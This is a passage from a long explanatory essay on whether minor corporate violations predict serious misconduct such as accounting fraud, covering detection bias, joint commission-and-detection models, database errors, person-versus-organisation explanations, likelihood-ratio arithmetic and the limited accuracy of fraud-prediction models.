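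A firm with two internal cases a week would have about 450 for each public one. Internal and public cases may differ greatly in seriousness, so this ratio does not measure the share of frauds that regulators miss. But Soltes concludes that enforcement statistics significantly understate serious misconduct as well.

Internal records also undercount misconduct, because employees report little of what they see, according to a study summarized in *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025). A company that sets up a trusted hotline will probably record more misconduct even if no more occurs. A board that judges its divisions by their number of internal cases could therefore end up punishing managers who encouraged employees to speak up.

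These figures make it plausible that chance largely determines which of a large company's many violations become public. But they can't show that companies are equally bad, because they cover only a few firms and the published averages don't show how much those firms differed.

### Estimating commission and detection together

Some researchers try to estimate hidden misconduct statistically. An ordinary regression on recorded frauds shows which companies commit fraud and get caught. A joint model has one equation for whether a company commits fraud and another for whether somebody detects it, with a fraud recorded only when both happen.

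To separate the two equations, researchers need factors that affect one but not the other. For example, an unexpected fall in a company's share price might attract investigators, but it can't have influenced a decision to commit fraud a year earlier. Researchers have to judge whether the fall really was unexpected, because if managers saw it coming and committed fraud to delay it, the model would treat a cause of fraud as a cause of detection.

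Separating how often companies commit fraud from how often they are caught can reveal effects hidden in the recorded figures. The thesis *Securities Fraud* found that large and institutional shareholders tend to discourage fraud by making detection more likely. Companies with such shareholders may therefore commit fewer frauds but have a larger share discovered, and the two effects can cancel out in the recorded figures. Similarly, a new policy that reduced fraud could look like a failure if it raised detection by more. Wang (2013) shows in *Corporate Securities Fraud* that older models can lead to mistaken judgements about anti-fraud policies.

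Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, found that fraud by companies going public became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when their optimism was extreme. They attributed this partly to changes in investors' monitoring. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* applies a joint model of the two probabilities to three earlier studies of restatements, and recommends that researchers who use restatements to measure accounting quality consider doing the same.

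These models can still give badly wrong answers if their assumptions are wrong. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested Wang's model on 2,000 simulated observations. Wang's model was more accurate than their own method when the simulated data followed its assumptions. When the true relationships were curved and the model assumed straight lines, its estimates of the probability of fraud were badly wrong. Their method did better in that test, but they had given it the correct probabilities of detection, which nobody knows for real companies.

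Hahn and colleagues stated their assumptions about detection and looked at how the results changed. They used 25,889 yearly observations of profitable US companies from 2004 to 2010, of which 0.5% had an SEC enforcement release. They assumed that misconduct had a 30% chance of discovery on average, and a higher chance at companies that were often in the news or whose employees could earn rewards for exposing it. Under these assumptions, companies with more cash appeared less likely to cheat, and those with higher income more likely.

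The researchers then added two plausible assumptions, that plenty of cash makes misconduct harder to discover and that high income attracts the SEC's attention. With the same data, both patterns reversed in their worked example, the food company ConAgra. Their estimates of the share of firms engaged in misconduct also depended heavily on the assumed rate of discovery, but did not exceed 15% in any version they tried.

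The link between minor violations and misreporting could be just as sensitive to assumptions about detection. Kedia and colleagues estimated that a company with an average violation record had a 0.44% chance per year of misreporting that led to an SEC release, compared with 0.55% for a company with a worse record. If the SEC catches a third of cases in both groups, the true rates are about 1.3% and 1.7%. If it catches 41% of cases at companies with worse records and still a third at the others, the difference disappears. If it catches 45%, companies with worse records misreport slightly less often than average. A fairly small difference in scrutiny, which nobody has measured, could therefore explain the whole result.

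### Duplicates, omissions and wrong dates

Databases may record even detected misconduct incorrectly. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2017) compared widely used databases of restatements, class actions and SEC releases with detailed histories of enforcement cases. It found that the choice of database can change the result of a statistical test. The databases left out cases, included events that had little to do with fraud, and often dated cases later than the first public news of them.

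The choice of source also changes how common fraud appears. Dyck, Morse and Zingales cite an average of 54 AAERs a year from 2001 to 2014, compared with 220 securities class actions.

Violation Tracker, the database of penalties that Miller used, has related problems. Oberheim and colleagues report that Homer and Maume found several entries for the same activity and had to remove the duplicates. Without that step, a company that paid two penalties for one spill would look like a repeat offender. Homer and Maume also thought they might have missed cases in which a company appeared under another name, which would make some repeat offenders look like first offenders. They still considered the database more accurate and complete than sources such as the Environmental Protection Agency's and OSHA's databases.

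Some agencies are also more active than others, so a company's violation count depends partly on which ones regulate it. Burns, Lynch and Smith used Violation Tracker to study 50 of the largest Fortune 500 companies, which averaged 12 violations a year. All 50 offended again within five years, so their records, like Sutherland's, are of little use for prediction.

Researchers need to know when an offence came to light as well as when it happened. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* shows that estimates of audit fees can be biased if researchers group misstatements that have come to light with those that have not. An auditor may charge more once a misstatement becomes public, but can't react to one that nobody has found.

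The same distinction helps test the sceptic's explanation. Suppose a company breaks a safety rule in 2015 and falsifies its accounts in 2016. The SEC finds the fraud in 2017, but inspectors don't learn of the safety breach until 2018. The company's safety record can't have led the SEC to the fraud. If minor and serious violations were still linked in such cases, the link would not be due to regulators following up a known offence, although a prominent company might still attract more attention from both agencies.

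### Evidence that depends less on scrutiny

Random inspections would provide an even better test. If a lottery decided which factories were inspected, those with and without records would be equally likely to get a visit, so a higher rate of violations among known offenders would suggest that they do commit more violations. Ideally, inspectors also wouldn't know a factory's record, because they may search longer where they expect to find a fault. MSHA's inspectors partly meet this standard because they visit every mine regularly, whatever its record. But they know each mine's history and may visit some mines more often than the minimum.

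Comparing people within one company removes the effect of regulators watching some companies more closely than others. Davidson and colleagues' comparison of chief executives with finance chiefs does this, as do comparisons of financial advisers at the same firm in the same county. Scrutiny can still differ between individuals. For example, a branch manager may read the emails of an adviser with a record but not those of a colleague without one.

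A record of misconduct in another domain is also less likely to attract the relevant regulator's scrutiny. The SEC has little reason to examine a company's accounts because a safety inspector cited an unguarded machine. Scrutiny can still carry over, because press attention may follow a company across domains and prosecutors may consider its whole record.

Customer complaints are better evidence of repeat offending than violations found in an inspection, because customers can report misconduct without a regulator looking for it. Customers are also probably less likely than a regulator to know an adviser's record, although anyone can look it up on BrokerCheck. But they must still notice the harm and decide to complain.

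*Corporate Crime and Punishment* used three such outside sources to study corporate misconduct in the 2010s:

- consumers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator
- whistleblowers' tips to the SEC
- reports in which financial institutions flagged suspicious activity involving insiders

All three generally rose. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* acknowledges that this may be because consumers learned about a new complaints service and whistleblowers heard about the large rewards. Mortgage complaints fell after July 2016 while other kinds rose, so growing familiarity with the service probably does not explain the whole trend. These national trends do not show whether companies with minor violations draw more complaints than others. A direct test would compare complaints per customer at banks with different enforcement records.

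Fatality data depend least on a regulator's attention. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from least to most exposed to detection bias. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could be swapped.

| Rank | Evidence | How a case enters the data |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Deaths at mines | A worker dies, and the mine must report it |
| 2 | Executives' trading profits, or company profits that just meet forecasts | Researchers calculate the result from published figures |
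| 3 | Complaints about financial advisers | A customer notices a loss and complains |
| 4 | Executives named by the SEC, compared within one company | The SEC chooses between people in a case it is already investigating |
| 5 | Restatements, compared between companies | The company, its auditor or a regulator finds a misstatement |
| 6 | SEC enforcement releases, compared between companies | The SEC finds a misstatement and decides to act |
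| 7 | Repeat violations recorded by the same agency | An inspector who may know the company's record finds another breach |

Evidence that ranks high can still be weak in other respects. A death, for example, may be an accident that no manager could have prevented.

Closer scrutiny can't easily explain the link between executives' private convictions and their trading profits, or between disabling injuries at a mine and later deaths. But it may explain some of the other mining results. Kelley and Roghanchi's models predicted violations much better than accidents, partly because violations are more common, but perhaps also because violation records depend partly on how inspectors work.

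## Whether persons, organisations or the first offence carry the link

Closer scrutiny probably inflates many of the links between minor and serious violations, but at least some seem to be real. Writers on business ethics often ask whether the fault lies with "bad apples", people who would misbehave anywhere, or with "bad barrels", organisations that would lead almost anyone to misbehave. A third possibility is escalation, in which a first offence makes later ones more likely, whoever committed it.

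These explanations predict different things when people move or when luck intervenes.

| Event | If the person matters | If the organisation matters | If the first offence matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive with a record leaves | The company's violations fall, and the executive offends elsewhere | The company's violations continue under the successor | Violations continue for as long as the company has something to hide |
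| An offender joins a clean firm | The offender keeps offending | The offender soon behaves like the new colleagues | The offender brings any habit along but leaves any hidden shortfall behind |
| A first offence happens by chance | Later risk stays the same | Later risk stays the same | Later risk rises |

A chance first offence might be a late report from a careful company whose office had closed in a storm.

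The explanations can also overlap, since the spread of misconduct after mergers between advisory firms suggests that people who commit misconduct can help to make it more common across an organisation.

### Surveys of unethical decisions at work

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. They found that the characteristics of individuals, of their organisations, and of the moral issue itself, such as how much harm an act would do, all helped to explain unethical choices. The research therefore gives little support to blaming only individuals or only organisations.

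Most of the underlying studies relied on what people said they would do or had done. An employee who pads his expenses may excuse himself by describing his company as corrupt, which would make the company's culture look more influential than it is. Several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. Kish-Gephart and colleagues suggest that people may act on impulse more often than researchers had assumed. If so, studies of intentions may understate how much these factors matter.

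The meta-analysis also did not test whether a minor offence on someone's record predicts a serious one. Even a perfect measure of behaviour would not separate the person's influence from the employer's, because dishonest people may choose to work for lax employers. Researchers can learn more by following people from one employer to the next.

### Where offenders go

The best data on such moves cover US financial advisers. Egan and colleagues found that of every 100 advisers with a new misconduct disclosure, 52 were still at the same firm a year later, 21 had joined another firm and 27 had left the industry. Only 19 of every 100 advisers without new misconduct left their firm in a year. Advisers whose misconduct had cost more were more likely to leave, so firms also seemed to take account of the harm.

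Offenders who found new jobs joined firms that paid almost $15,000 less a year than those joined by other people leaving the same employer at the same time. Their new firms also had about 25% fewer advisers than the average new employer and employed a larger share of people with misconduct records. The results were similar for advisers whose firms had dissolved. Everyone at those firms had to look for work, so the pattern doesn't depend on which honest advisers left.

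Firms with more misconduct were also more tolerant of it. At an average firm, an adviser with new misconduct was about 33 percentage points more likely to leave than a colleague without it. At a firm with a misconduct rate one standard deviation above average, the difference was 24 points. Such firms also recruited more offenders. For each additional percentage point in a firm's misconduct rate, the share of its next recruits with a recent misconduct disclosure was 0.72 points higher.

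Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". They suggest that tolerant firms survive because some customers don't know they can look up an adviser's record. Consistent with this, firms that served ordinary households had a yearly misconduct rate about 0.2 percentage points higher than other firms, a large gap when the average is 0.6%.

The people in charge may matter too. Misconduct was about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record, although the same paper's introduction says "more than twice". The lower figure matches the detailed results, a difference of 0.22 percentage points on a base of 0.60%. But the researchers knew who ran each firm only in 2015, so an executive counted in a firm's 2008 figures might have joined in 2013, perhaps because the firm was already willing to hire people with records.

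### Why sorting makes the explanations hard to separate

Suppose that 2% of advisers at pushy brokerages commit misconduct each year, compared with 0.4% at careful ones. The pushy firms may hire dishonest people, which is a form of sorting called matching on misconduct, or their sales targets could be enough to corrupt anybody.

Suppose an adviser at a pushy firm commits misconduct and loses her job. If her character is the cause, her risk stays at 2% wherever she works next. If sales targets are the cause, her risk would fall to 0.4% at a careful firm. But careful firms won't hire her, so she joins another pushy firm and her risk stays at 2%. A researcher who followed her couldn't tell which cause was responsible.

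Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by studying people who make the unusual move from a pushy firm to a careful one. Even then, the careful firm might have hired someone because it found out that the complaint against her was unfair. A low rate of reoffending among such recruits could therefore reflect the firm's good selection more than any improvement in their behaviour. The merger study avoided this problem because the advisers hadn't chosen their new coworkers, but it included too few offenders to show whether they improve alongside better-behaved colleagues.

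Another partial solution is to compare advisers at the same firm. When Egan and colleagues did this, about four-fifths of the extra risk associated with an adviser's record remained. If only the firm mattered, none of it should have remained, so this is strong evidence against a purely organisational explanation.

The missing fifth doesn't measure how much firms matter, though, because dishonest advisers may gather at certain firms. If they do, a comparison within firms removes part of the effect of character along with the effect of the firm. The remaining four-fifths also reflects more than character. Advisers who reoffended were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit a particular type of offence if they had committed it before, which could reflect a trick they had learned or a job in which they were still selling the same risky product.

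For executives, the closest equivalent is Kedia and colleagues' study of chief executives who had worked at more than one company. Both the executive's identity and the company's record helped to predict misreporting, so some of the risk seems to move with the executive and some seems to stay with the company. But boards don't choose chief executives at random. A company with falling profits may look for an aggressive new leader, and the falling profits could lead to misreporting no matter who gets the job.

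When a factory changes owner, the organisation changes around the people who work there, which helps to separate the influence of the two. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe research by Gray and Deily in which plants owned by the same firm tended to have similar compliance, as one would expect if head office set the standard. But Gray later found that a change of owner had little effect on compliance. If head office were responsible, a plant's record should have moved towards that of its new owner's other plants.

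Sorting could explain both results if careful companies tend to buy plants that are already well run. Or compliance may depend on a plant's equipment and local managers, which a new owner may leave in place for years. The relevant organisation might then be a single site, and a regulator would be wrong to judge it by its parent company's record.

### Using the order of offences

Comparisons between people and organisations concern stable differences. To find out whether a first offence itself affects the chance of later ones (state dependence), researchers can use panel data, which track the same people or companies over time.

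Observing each company only twice isn't enough to tell whether a first violation makes another more likely or whether some companies were already at higher risk. Suppose that 500 careful companies each have a 5% chance of a violation every year, 500 careless ones have a 25% chance, and no violation affects any other. In the first year, 25 careful and 125 careless companies commit a violation. Those 150 companies have an average risk of 21.7% in the second year, compared with 13.8% for the other 850. A first-year violation predicts a second-year one here only because companies with a violation are more likely to be careless.

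With three years of data, the timing of violations can help show whether one violation makes another more likely. If each company's risk is constant, a company with exactly two violations is as likely to have them in years 1 and 3 as in years 1 and 2. If each violation raises the risk in the following year, the two should fall in consecutive years more often. The table compares the example above with one in which all 1,000 companies start with a 15% risk, which rises to 40% in the year after a violation.

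| Years with a violation | Companies, if only stable differences matter | Companies, if each violation raises the next year's risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 and 3 | 25 | 51 |
| 1 and 3 | 25 | 14 |

Real studies apply the same idea using statistical models that can also allow for age, circumstances and general trends. The studies estimate how much people or companies differ in their underlying risk, then test whether a recent offence adds to that risk.

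An important weakness of the method is that violations can bunch together even when the first didn't cause the second. A company that is short of cash for two years, for example, might commit several violations in that time. Bunching also appears if a regulator inspects more often after a violation, or records one incident twice. Panel data can rule out traits that never change as the cause, but not problems that last for a year or two.

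Criminologists have used this approach to study individuals, with mixed results. Nagin and Paternoster (1991), in *On the Relationship of Past and Future Participation in Delinquency*, surveyed the same people three times. Past offending still predicted later offending after they allowed for unmeasured differences between people. They concluded that state dependence was the main reason for the link and suggested that a first offence may weaken a person's inhibitions.

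By contrast, a study with longer records, covering all convictions of 403 males from age 10 to 31, found that the link between past and later crime shrank greatly once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Three of the four background factors measured, which included parents' crimes and a taste for risk, were about as strongly linked to crime late in the period as early on.

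In a more recent study of serious young offenders, *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*, Mancino, Navarro and Rivers used psychological tests to measure some of the differences between offenders that earlier researchers could only infer. They found that state dependence and lasting differences both mattered more than accumulated criminal experience, which had small effects.

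In their review *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Nagin and Paternoster (2000) point out that a lasting antisocial trait should show up in many parts of a person's life, including work and marriage. By that reasoning, links between very different kinds of offence are better evidence for stable differences than for state dependence.

### What is known about companies

These results may not apply to companies. A convicted teenager can lose jobs and friends, which leaves him with less to lose by offending again. A manufacturer fined for a late report suffers no comparable loss. A company's lasting traits may also change sooner than a person's, because it can replace its managers or merge with a competitor.

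Researchers have found it hard even to describe how companies' violations change over time. Kluin and colleagues reviewed longitudinal studies and found that most did not explicitly examine how a company's offending developed. They also found that some groups of companies had stable records, while the records of others changed.

*Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,975 yearly safety inspections of 567 Dutch companies that handled large amounts of hazardous substances. Most had an inspection at least every three years, so differences in scrutiny should matter less than in most studies. A small group of persistent violators committed a disproportionate share of the violations. A company's sector and other available characteristics were only weakly related to its pattern of violations, so the persistent violators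 differed from the rest mostly in ways the researchers hadn't measured.

They also describe a study by Meester and colleagues of 4,036 Dutch inland shipping companies, which fell into four groups. One had a steadily high rate of violations, one a steadily low rate, one a rising rate and one a falling rate. Stable differences between companies can explain the two steady groups but not the other two. A rate could rise because early violations led to later ones, or because something else was getting worse, such as a company's finances. Other research found that companies under financial stress broke more safety rules, although this seemed to change as bankruptcy approached.

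*Corporate recidivism in emerging economies* explains repeat offending by Chinese companies through path dependence, the idea that earlier choices restrict later ones. This is close to state dependence. But the study also finds that conditions inside a company influence repeated misconduct, and that finding would fit a lasting weakness in the company just as well.

None of these studies clearly separates the effect of a company's first violation from the effect of whatever caused it. The best evidence that a first offence matters comes from laboratory experiments, where people were randomly given an early opportunity to cheat, and from accounting, where a company that borrows from next quarter's profit then has a gap to hide. Kluin and colleagues leave open how far frequent minor violations predict gross disregard of the rules later.

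### Replacing the person, repairing the controls or stopping the first lapse

If the person is the cause, a company should replace the offender, though this may work well for the company and do little for everyone else. Of the advisers who left their firms after misconduct, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of other leavers. A regulator who wants to protect investors therefore has to track offenders when they change firms, or bar the worst from the industry.

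If the organisation is the cause, its controls or targets need to change, because anyone who replaced the offender would face the same pressures. Shirley offers some evidence that settlements can help. Companies that pleaded guilty to financial crimes were more likely to have weak internal controls afterwards than companies that reached agreements without a conviction. But prosecutors may have offered agreements to companies that were already improving, and specific requirements such as a new compliance programme did not clearly reduce later crime.

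If a first offence causes later ones, regulators should concentrate on companies whose records are still fairly clean. Shimshack and Ward (2019) found a different reason to do so. They estimated that under the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. Regulators can maintain the threat of punishment against these companies with fewer sanctions, because companies that seldom break the rules seldom have to be punished, though they were no more sensitive to the threat than frequent violators. The policy could therefore be worthwhile even if first violations don't cause later ones.

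An observer unsure which explanation applies can start by looking at what happened after earlier changes of manager. If a plant has received citations at the same rate under three successive managers, dismissing the fourth will probably not help. If the citations began when a particular manager arrived, and her previous plant improved after she left, the case for replacing her is much stronger.

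## How much a minor violation tells an observer

An observer can use a minor violation to forecast a serious one without knowing which explanation is right. The quality of the forecast depends on the base rate of serious violations and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common minor violations are among serious violators than among others.

### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

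Davidson and colleagues found a private legal record for 22 of the 109 chief executives (20.2%) at companies that had committed accounting fraud, and for 5 of the 109 (4.6%) at matched companies. The likelihood ratio is 20.2 ÷ 4.6, or about 4.4.

Suppose 1% of companies commit fraud in a given period. The odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 4.4 gives 4.4 to 99, a probability of 4.4 ÷ 103.4, or about 4%. If 10% of companies commit fraud, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4.4 gives 4.4 to 9, a probability of 4.4 ÷ 13.4, or about 33%.

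The same calculation works for executives with only minor offences, such as speeding. The fraud companies had ten (9.2%) and the others had five (4.6%), so the likelihood ratio is 2. At a base rate of 1%, the odds become 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

| Chief executive's private record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud if the base rate is 1% | Probability of fraud if the base rate is 10% |
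|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any offence | 4.4 | 4% | 33% |
| Minor offences only | 2.0 | 2% | 18% |
| No offence | 0.84 | 0.8% | 9% |

A chief executive's clean record is barely reassuring, because 80% of the chief executives at fraud companies also had clean records. If 1% of 10,000 companies committed fraud, there would be 100 fraud companies and 9,900 honest ones. About 20 of the fraud companies and 454 of the honest ones would have a chief executive with a record. A regulator who investigated all 474 would find 20 frauds and miss 80.

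The right base rate depends on what counts as fraud. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reports that SEC enforcement releases covered 964 of 146,045 firm-years from 1991 to 2014, or 0.7%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales put securities fraud, including undetected cases, at about 10% of large US companies in an average year. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* counted 6,790 frauds in 48,746 firm-years at Chinese listed companies, or 14%, presumably under a broader definition. Applying the 4.4 to a base rate that includes undetected fraud requires assuming that private records are as common among executives whose fraud went undetected as among those the SEC caught.

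These probabilities are illustrations, not estimates for ordinary companies, because the ratios come from a matched sample. The counts behind the ratios are also small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 1.7 to 11 for the ratio of 4.4, and 0.7 to 5.7 for the minor offenders' ratio of 2. The second interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

### What makes the signal stronger or weaker

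A minor violation helps predict serious ones only if serious violators commit it more often than others do. To make several findings comparable, the next table gives likelihood ratios calculated from each study's figures.

| What the observer learns | Outcome | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Adviser had a misconduct disclosure last year (Egan and colleagues) | New misconduct this year | 20 |
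| Adviser has any past misconduct (Egan and colleagues) | New misconduct this year | 4.8 |
| Adviser had a misconduct disclosure nine years ago (Egan and colleagues) | New misconduct this year | 2.5 |
| Company shares a director with a misstating company (Chiu and colleagues) | Starts to misstate its accounts | 1.5 |
| Adviser had a criminal record before entering the profession (Law) | Customer complaint | 1.3 |
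| Company's violation record is one standard deviation worse than average (Kedia and colleagues) | Misreporting that leads to an SEC release | 1.25 |

Same-domain records are at the top of the table. *Forecasting the risk at infractions* supports this for companies, because its forecasts of listed companies' infractions improved significantly when the models included earlier infractions. Recency matters about as much as domain. Even if half of the ratio of 20 for last year's disclosures came from double counting, the remaining 10 would be far above the ratio for a disclosure from nine years ago.

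The type of non-financial violation may matter too. *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that worker-safety violations, like wage theft, were more common when companies risked missing an earnings target, while financial misconduct seemed to come before environmental violations. A safety citation may therefore be an early sign of pressure to inflate profits, while an environmental violation may appear only after the accounts are false.

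The executive study gives little support for treating five offences as a worse sign than one. More chief executives had records at fraud companies than at control companies, but those with records had a similar number of offences in both groups. The 22 at fraud companies had 38 offences, or 1.7 each, and the five at control companies had nine, or 1.8 each. This is weak evidence because the control group had only five offenders. Persistence does seem to matter for companies, since Kedia and colleagues found the strongest link to misreporting at those that had violations in most years.

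Severity made a clearer difference among the executives. Twelve chief executives at fraud companies (11%) had committed serious private offences, compared with none at the control companies. The ratio between the two rates can't be calculated when the control rate is zero, but the true rate among the controls was probably below 2.7%. If it were higher, a sample of 109 would include no such executive less than one time in 20. The ratio is therefore probably at least 4.

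Concealment should strengthen the signal because it rules out some innocent explanations. A busy plant manager may forget a safety test, but a manager who signs a form saying the test was done when it wasn't has lied. The size of this effect is unknown. Neither Miller nor Kedia and colleagues distinguished between violations that companies had hidden and violations they had admitted.

A company's response to a discovered violation is informative only if a careless company would have responded differently. Fan and colleagues found that US manufacturers tended to correct the breach an inspector had cited without making wider improvements. If almost every company cited for a missing machine guard replaces it, the replacement tells an observer little. A company that also searches its other plants for missing guards and reports what it finds gives better evidence of care, because a company doing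 the minimum would be unlikely to pay for the search.

### Combining weak signals

When signals are independent, an observer can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose a company has a poor safety record (a ratio of 1.25), a director linked to a company that misstated its accounts (1.5) and a chief executive with a speeding conviction (2). The combined ratio is 3.75, which would raise a 1% probability of fraud to about 3.6%.

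Independence here means that, among fraudulent companies, those with one signal are no more likely than the rest to have another, and that the same holds among honest companies. Signals are often not independent. Suppose that 20% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones file their reports late, and that the same percentages receive small fines. Each signal has a ratio of 2. If they are independent, 4% of fraudulent companies and 1% of honest ones have both, so the combined ratio is 4. But if the regulator fines every late filer and nobody else, the same companies have both signals, so the combined ratio is still 2.

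The error from treating related signals as independent grows with each signal. Five independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 32 and raise a 1% probability to 24%. Five signals that always appear together would raise it to only 2%. An investigator may count a late report, the resulting fine, a newspaper story about the fine, a warning letter and a note in the auditor's file as five pieces of evidence, even though they all describe one late report.

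Most real signals partly overlap. In the executive study, chief executives' legal records correlated only 0.13 with the F-score and still predicted fraud after the researchers controlled for it, so an auditor would learn something from both. The overlap is larger in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026), which compared 109 earnings calls before restatements with 218 calls at similar companies. The wording of the calls helped identify the restating companies, as did public facts such as size and losses. Adding the wording to those facts produced no detectable improvement, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful one.

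New signals may also overlap with a company's violation record. According to George Mason University's *Clues to accounting fraud are hiding in plain sight* (2025), researchers used a language model to sort the wording of more than 40,000 accounting job adverts into "rule-bender", "rule-follower" and neutral. If a company advertises for rule-benders because its managers tolerate violations, its adverts and its violation record both partly reflect that tolerance.

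The best way to avoid counting overlapping signals twice is to fit one statistical model to all of them, using data from past cases, so that each signal counts only for the information it adds to the others. An observer without such data can group the signals by likely cause and count each group once.

### How well fraud models work

The F-score, which Dechow and colleagues published in 2011, is the usual standard of comparison. It combines seven facts from a company's accounts:

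- accruals, which are profits recorded before or after the cash changes hands
- the change in money owed by customers
- the change in inventory
- the share of assets other than cash, property and equipment
- the change in cash sales
- the change in return on assets
- whether the company issued shares or debt

Bao, Ke and colleagues tried to improve on such models with machine learning in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (2020). They trained an algorithm on 28 raw figures from companies' accounts and tested it on each year from 2003 to 2008. They left a gap between the training years and each test year because fraud takes time to emerge. Each year, the model flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. Of about 360 flagged cases, 16 were frauds, a predictive value of 4.5%, compared with 2.63% for the older type of model.

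Walker found that 17 of the 413 frauds in the dataset had two identification numbers. The researchers had meant to keep the algorithm from training on earlier years of a fraud it would later be tested on, but the double numbering let this happen in some cases. The parts supplier Delphi, for example, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004, and its fraud appeared under one number in the training data and another in the test data. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model detected nine frauds instead of 16, and its predictive value fell to 2.5%, slightly below the older model's.

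Bao, Ke and colleagues replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* (2021) that the problem did not change their conclusions. In 2022 they published a correction acknowledging an error that had improved the model's performance. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) reports the corrected results, in which the new model found ten frauds and the older one eight. The new model had originally scored 75% better than the older one on a measure that rewards a model for putting true frauds near the top of its list, but after the correction it scored 13% worse.

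It remained about 8% better on the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest case. The corrected AUC was 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the researchers' own *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) argued that a regulator who can investigate only a few companies cares mostly about the highest-scoring ones.

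Gow argued for some form of retraction, possibly with a corrected republication. Klein (2023) reports in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* that the journal closed the case after its reviewers found that the evidence did not definitively establish misconduct. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critique, considers the investigation inadequate. Either way, the corrected model is not clearly better than the original for a regulator with a short list. The probability of fraud is between 2% and 3% for companies flagged by either model, up from about 0.7% before flagging.

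More recent tests are no more encouraging. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models could find fraud in Japanese annual reports. The best models did only marginally better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later ones may do better. The task was easier than a regulator's in one respect, because 122 of the 224 test reports were fraudulent. In the full collection of about 41,700 reports, the researchers had identified 668 frauds, or 1.6%.

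Efe and colleagues' model used public facts to predict restatements, with an AUC of 0.65. When they trained it on cases up to 2019 and tested it on later ones, its AUC fell to 0.59. A large language model given the call transcripts had an AUC of 0.67. However, it identified the exact company in 66% of the transcripts even after the researchers had masked the names. It was also released after the restatements, so its training data may have included some of the outcomes.

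A model can have high accuracy but low predictive value. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) reports 73% overall accuracy in forecasting misreporting, and a 91% success rate for companies one year away from it. If only 1% of companies misreport, a model that classified every company as honest would be 99% accurate. If the paper's model were also 73% accurate for honest companies, it would wrongly flag 27% of them. The likelihood ratio would then be 91 ÷ 27, or about 3.4, and at the same 1% base rate a flagged company would have about a 3% chance of misreporting.

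### What past violations add to the models

Few studies have measured how much a record of minor violations improves forecasts of serious ones. For late reports, Efe and colleagues come closest. They tested a model that used only two warning signs from the previous year: a notice that a financial report would be late and a change of auditor. Its AUC was 0.55, meaning it ranked a restating company above a similar company that had not restated about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the F-score to their full set of public facts did not improve predictions.

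Kedia and colleagues' results suggest that a company's wider violation record modestly improves predictions of fraud. If a model flags a company with a 2.5% probability of fraud, a violation record one standard deviation worse than average would raise that probability to about 3.1%. A minor conviction with a ratio of 2 would raise it from 2.5% to about 4.9%, if that ratio is correct and the conviction is independent of everything in the model. Neither figure comes from a direct test of such a forecast.

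### When a weak signal justifies action

A 2% probability of fraud can be high enough to justify one action and far too low to justify another. Suppose an extra audit check costs $15,000 and would save $1 million if the company is committing fraud. The check is worth making when the probability of fraud is above 15,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.5%. If the probability is 1% at an ordinary company and 2% at one whose chief executive has a minor conviction, the check is worth making only at the second company.

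The conviction changes the auditor's decision here only because it raises the probability above the threshold. If the check cost $5,000, the auditor should make it at every company, including those whose chief executive has a clean record. If it cost $50,000, a minor conviction would not justify it.

A sanction needs a much higher probability of guilt because it harms the innocent. If a board considers dismissing an honest chief executive nine times as bad as keeping a dishonest one, it should dismiss only when the probability of fraud is above 90%. If boards dismissed every chief executive with a 2% probability of fraud, 98 of every 100 dismissed would be innocent of fraud. A board can still penalise the minor offence itself.

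Inexpensive checks can help identify which companies to investigate fully before any sanction is considered. Of the 474 companies whose chief executives have records, 20 are committing fraud. If a quick review of the accounts caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged 8% of honest companies, it would flag 16 fraudulent companies and about 36 honest ones, raising the probability of fraud from 4% to about 31% among those flagged. A full investigation of those 52 companies might then be worthwhile, and only its findings could justify a sanction. The review must use new evidence, because a reviewer swayed by the conviction would be counting it twice.

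Even the best fraud models produce too many false alarms for some users. Beneish and Vorst compared seven models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* and found more than 100 false alarms for each fraud correctly flagged. They concluded that all seven were too costly for auditors. For investors, only the F-score at strict cut-offs and the older M-Score were worth using. Beneish devised the M-Score himself, so an independent comparison would be useful. The Kelley School of Business, where he teaches, reports that newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as the M-Score but raised many more false alarms.

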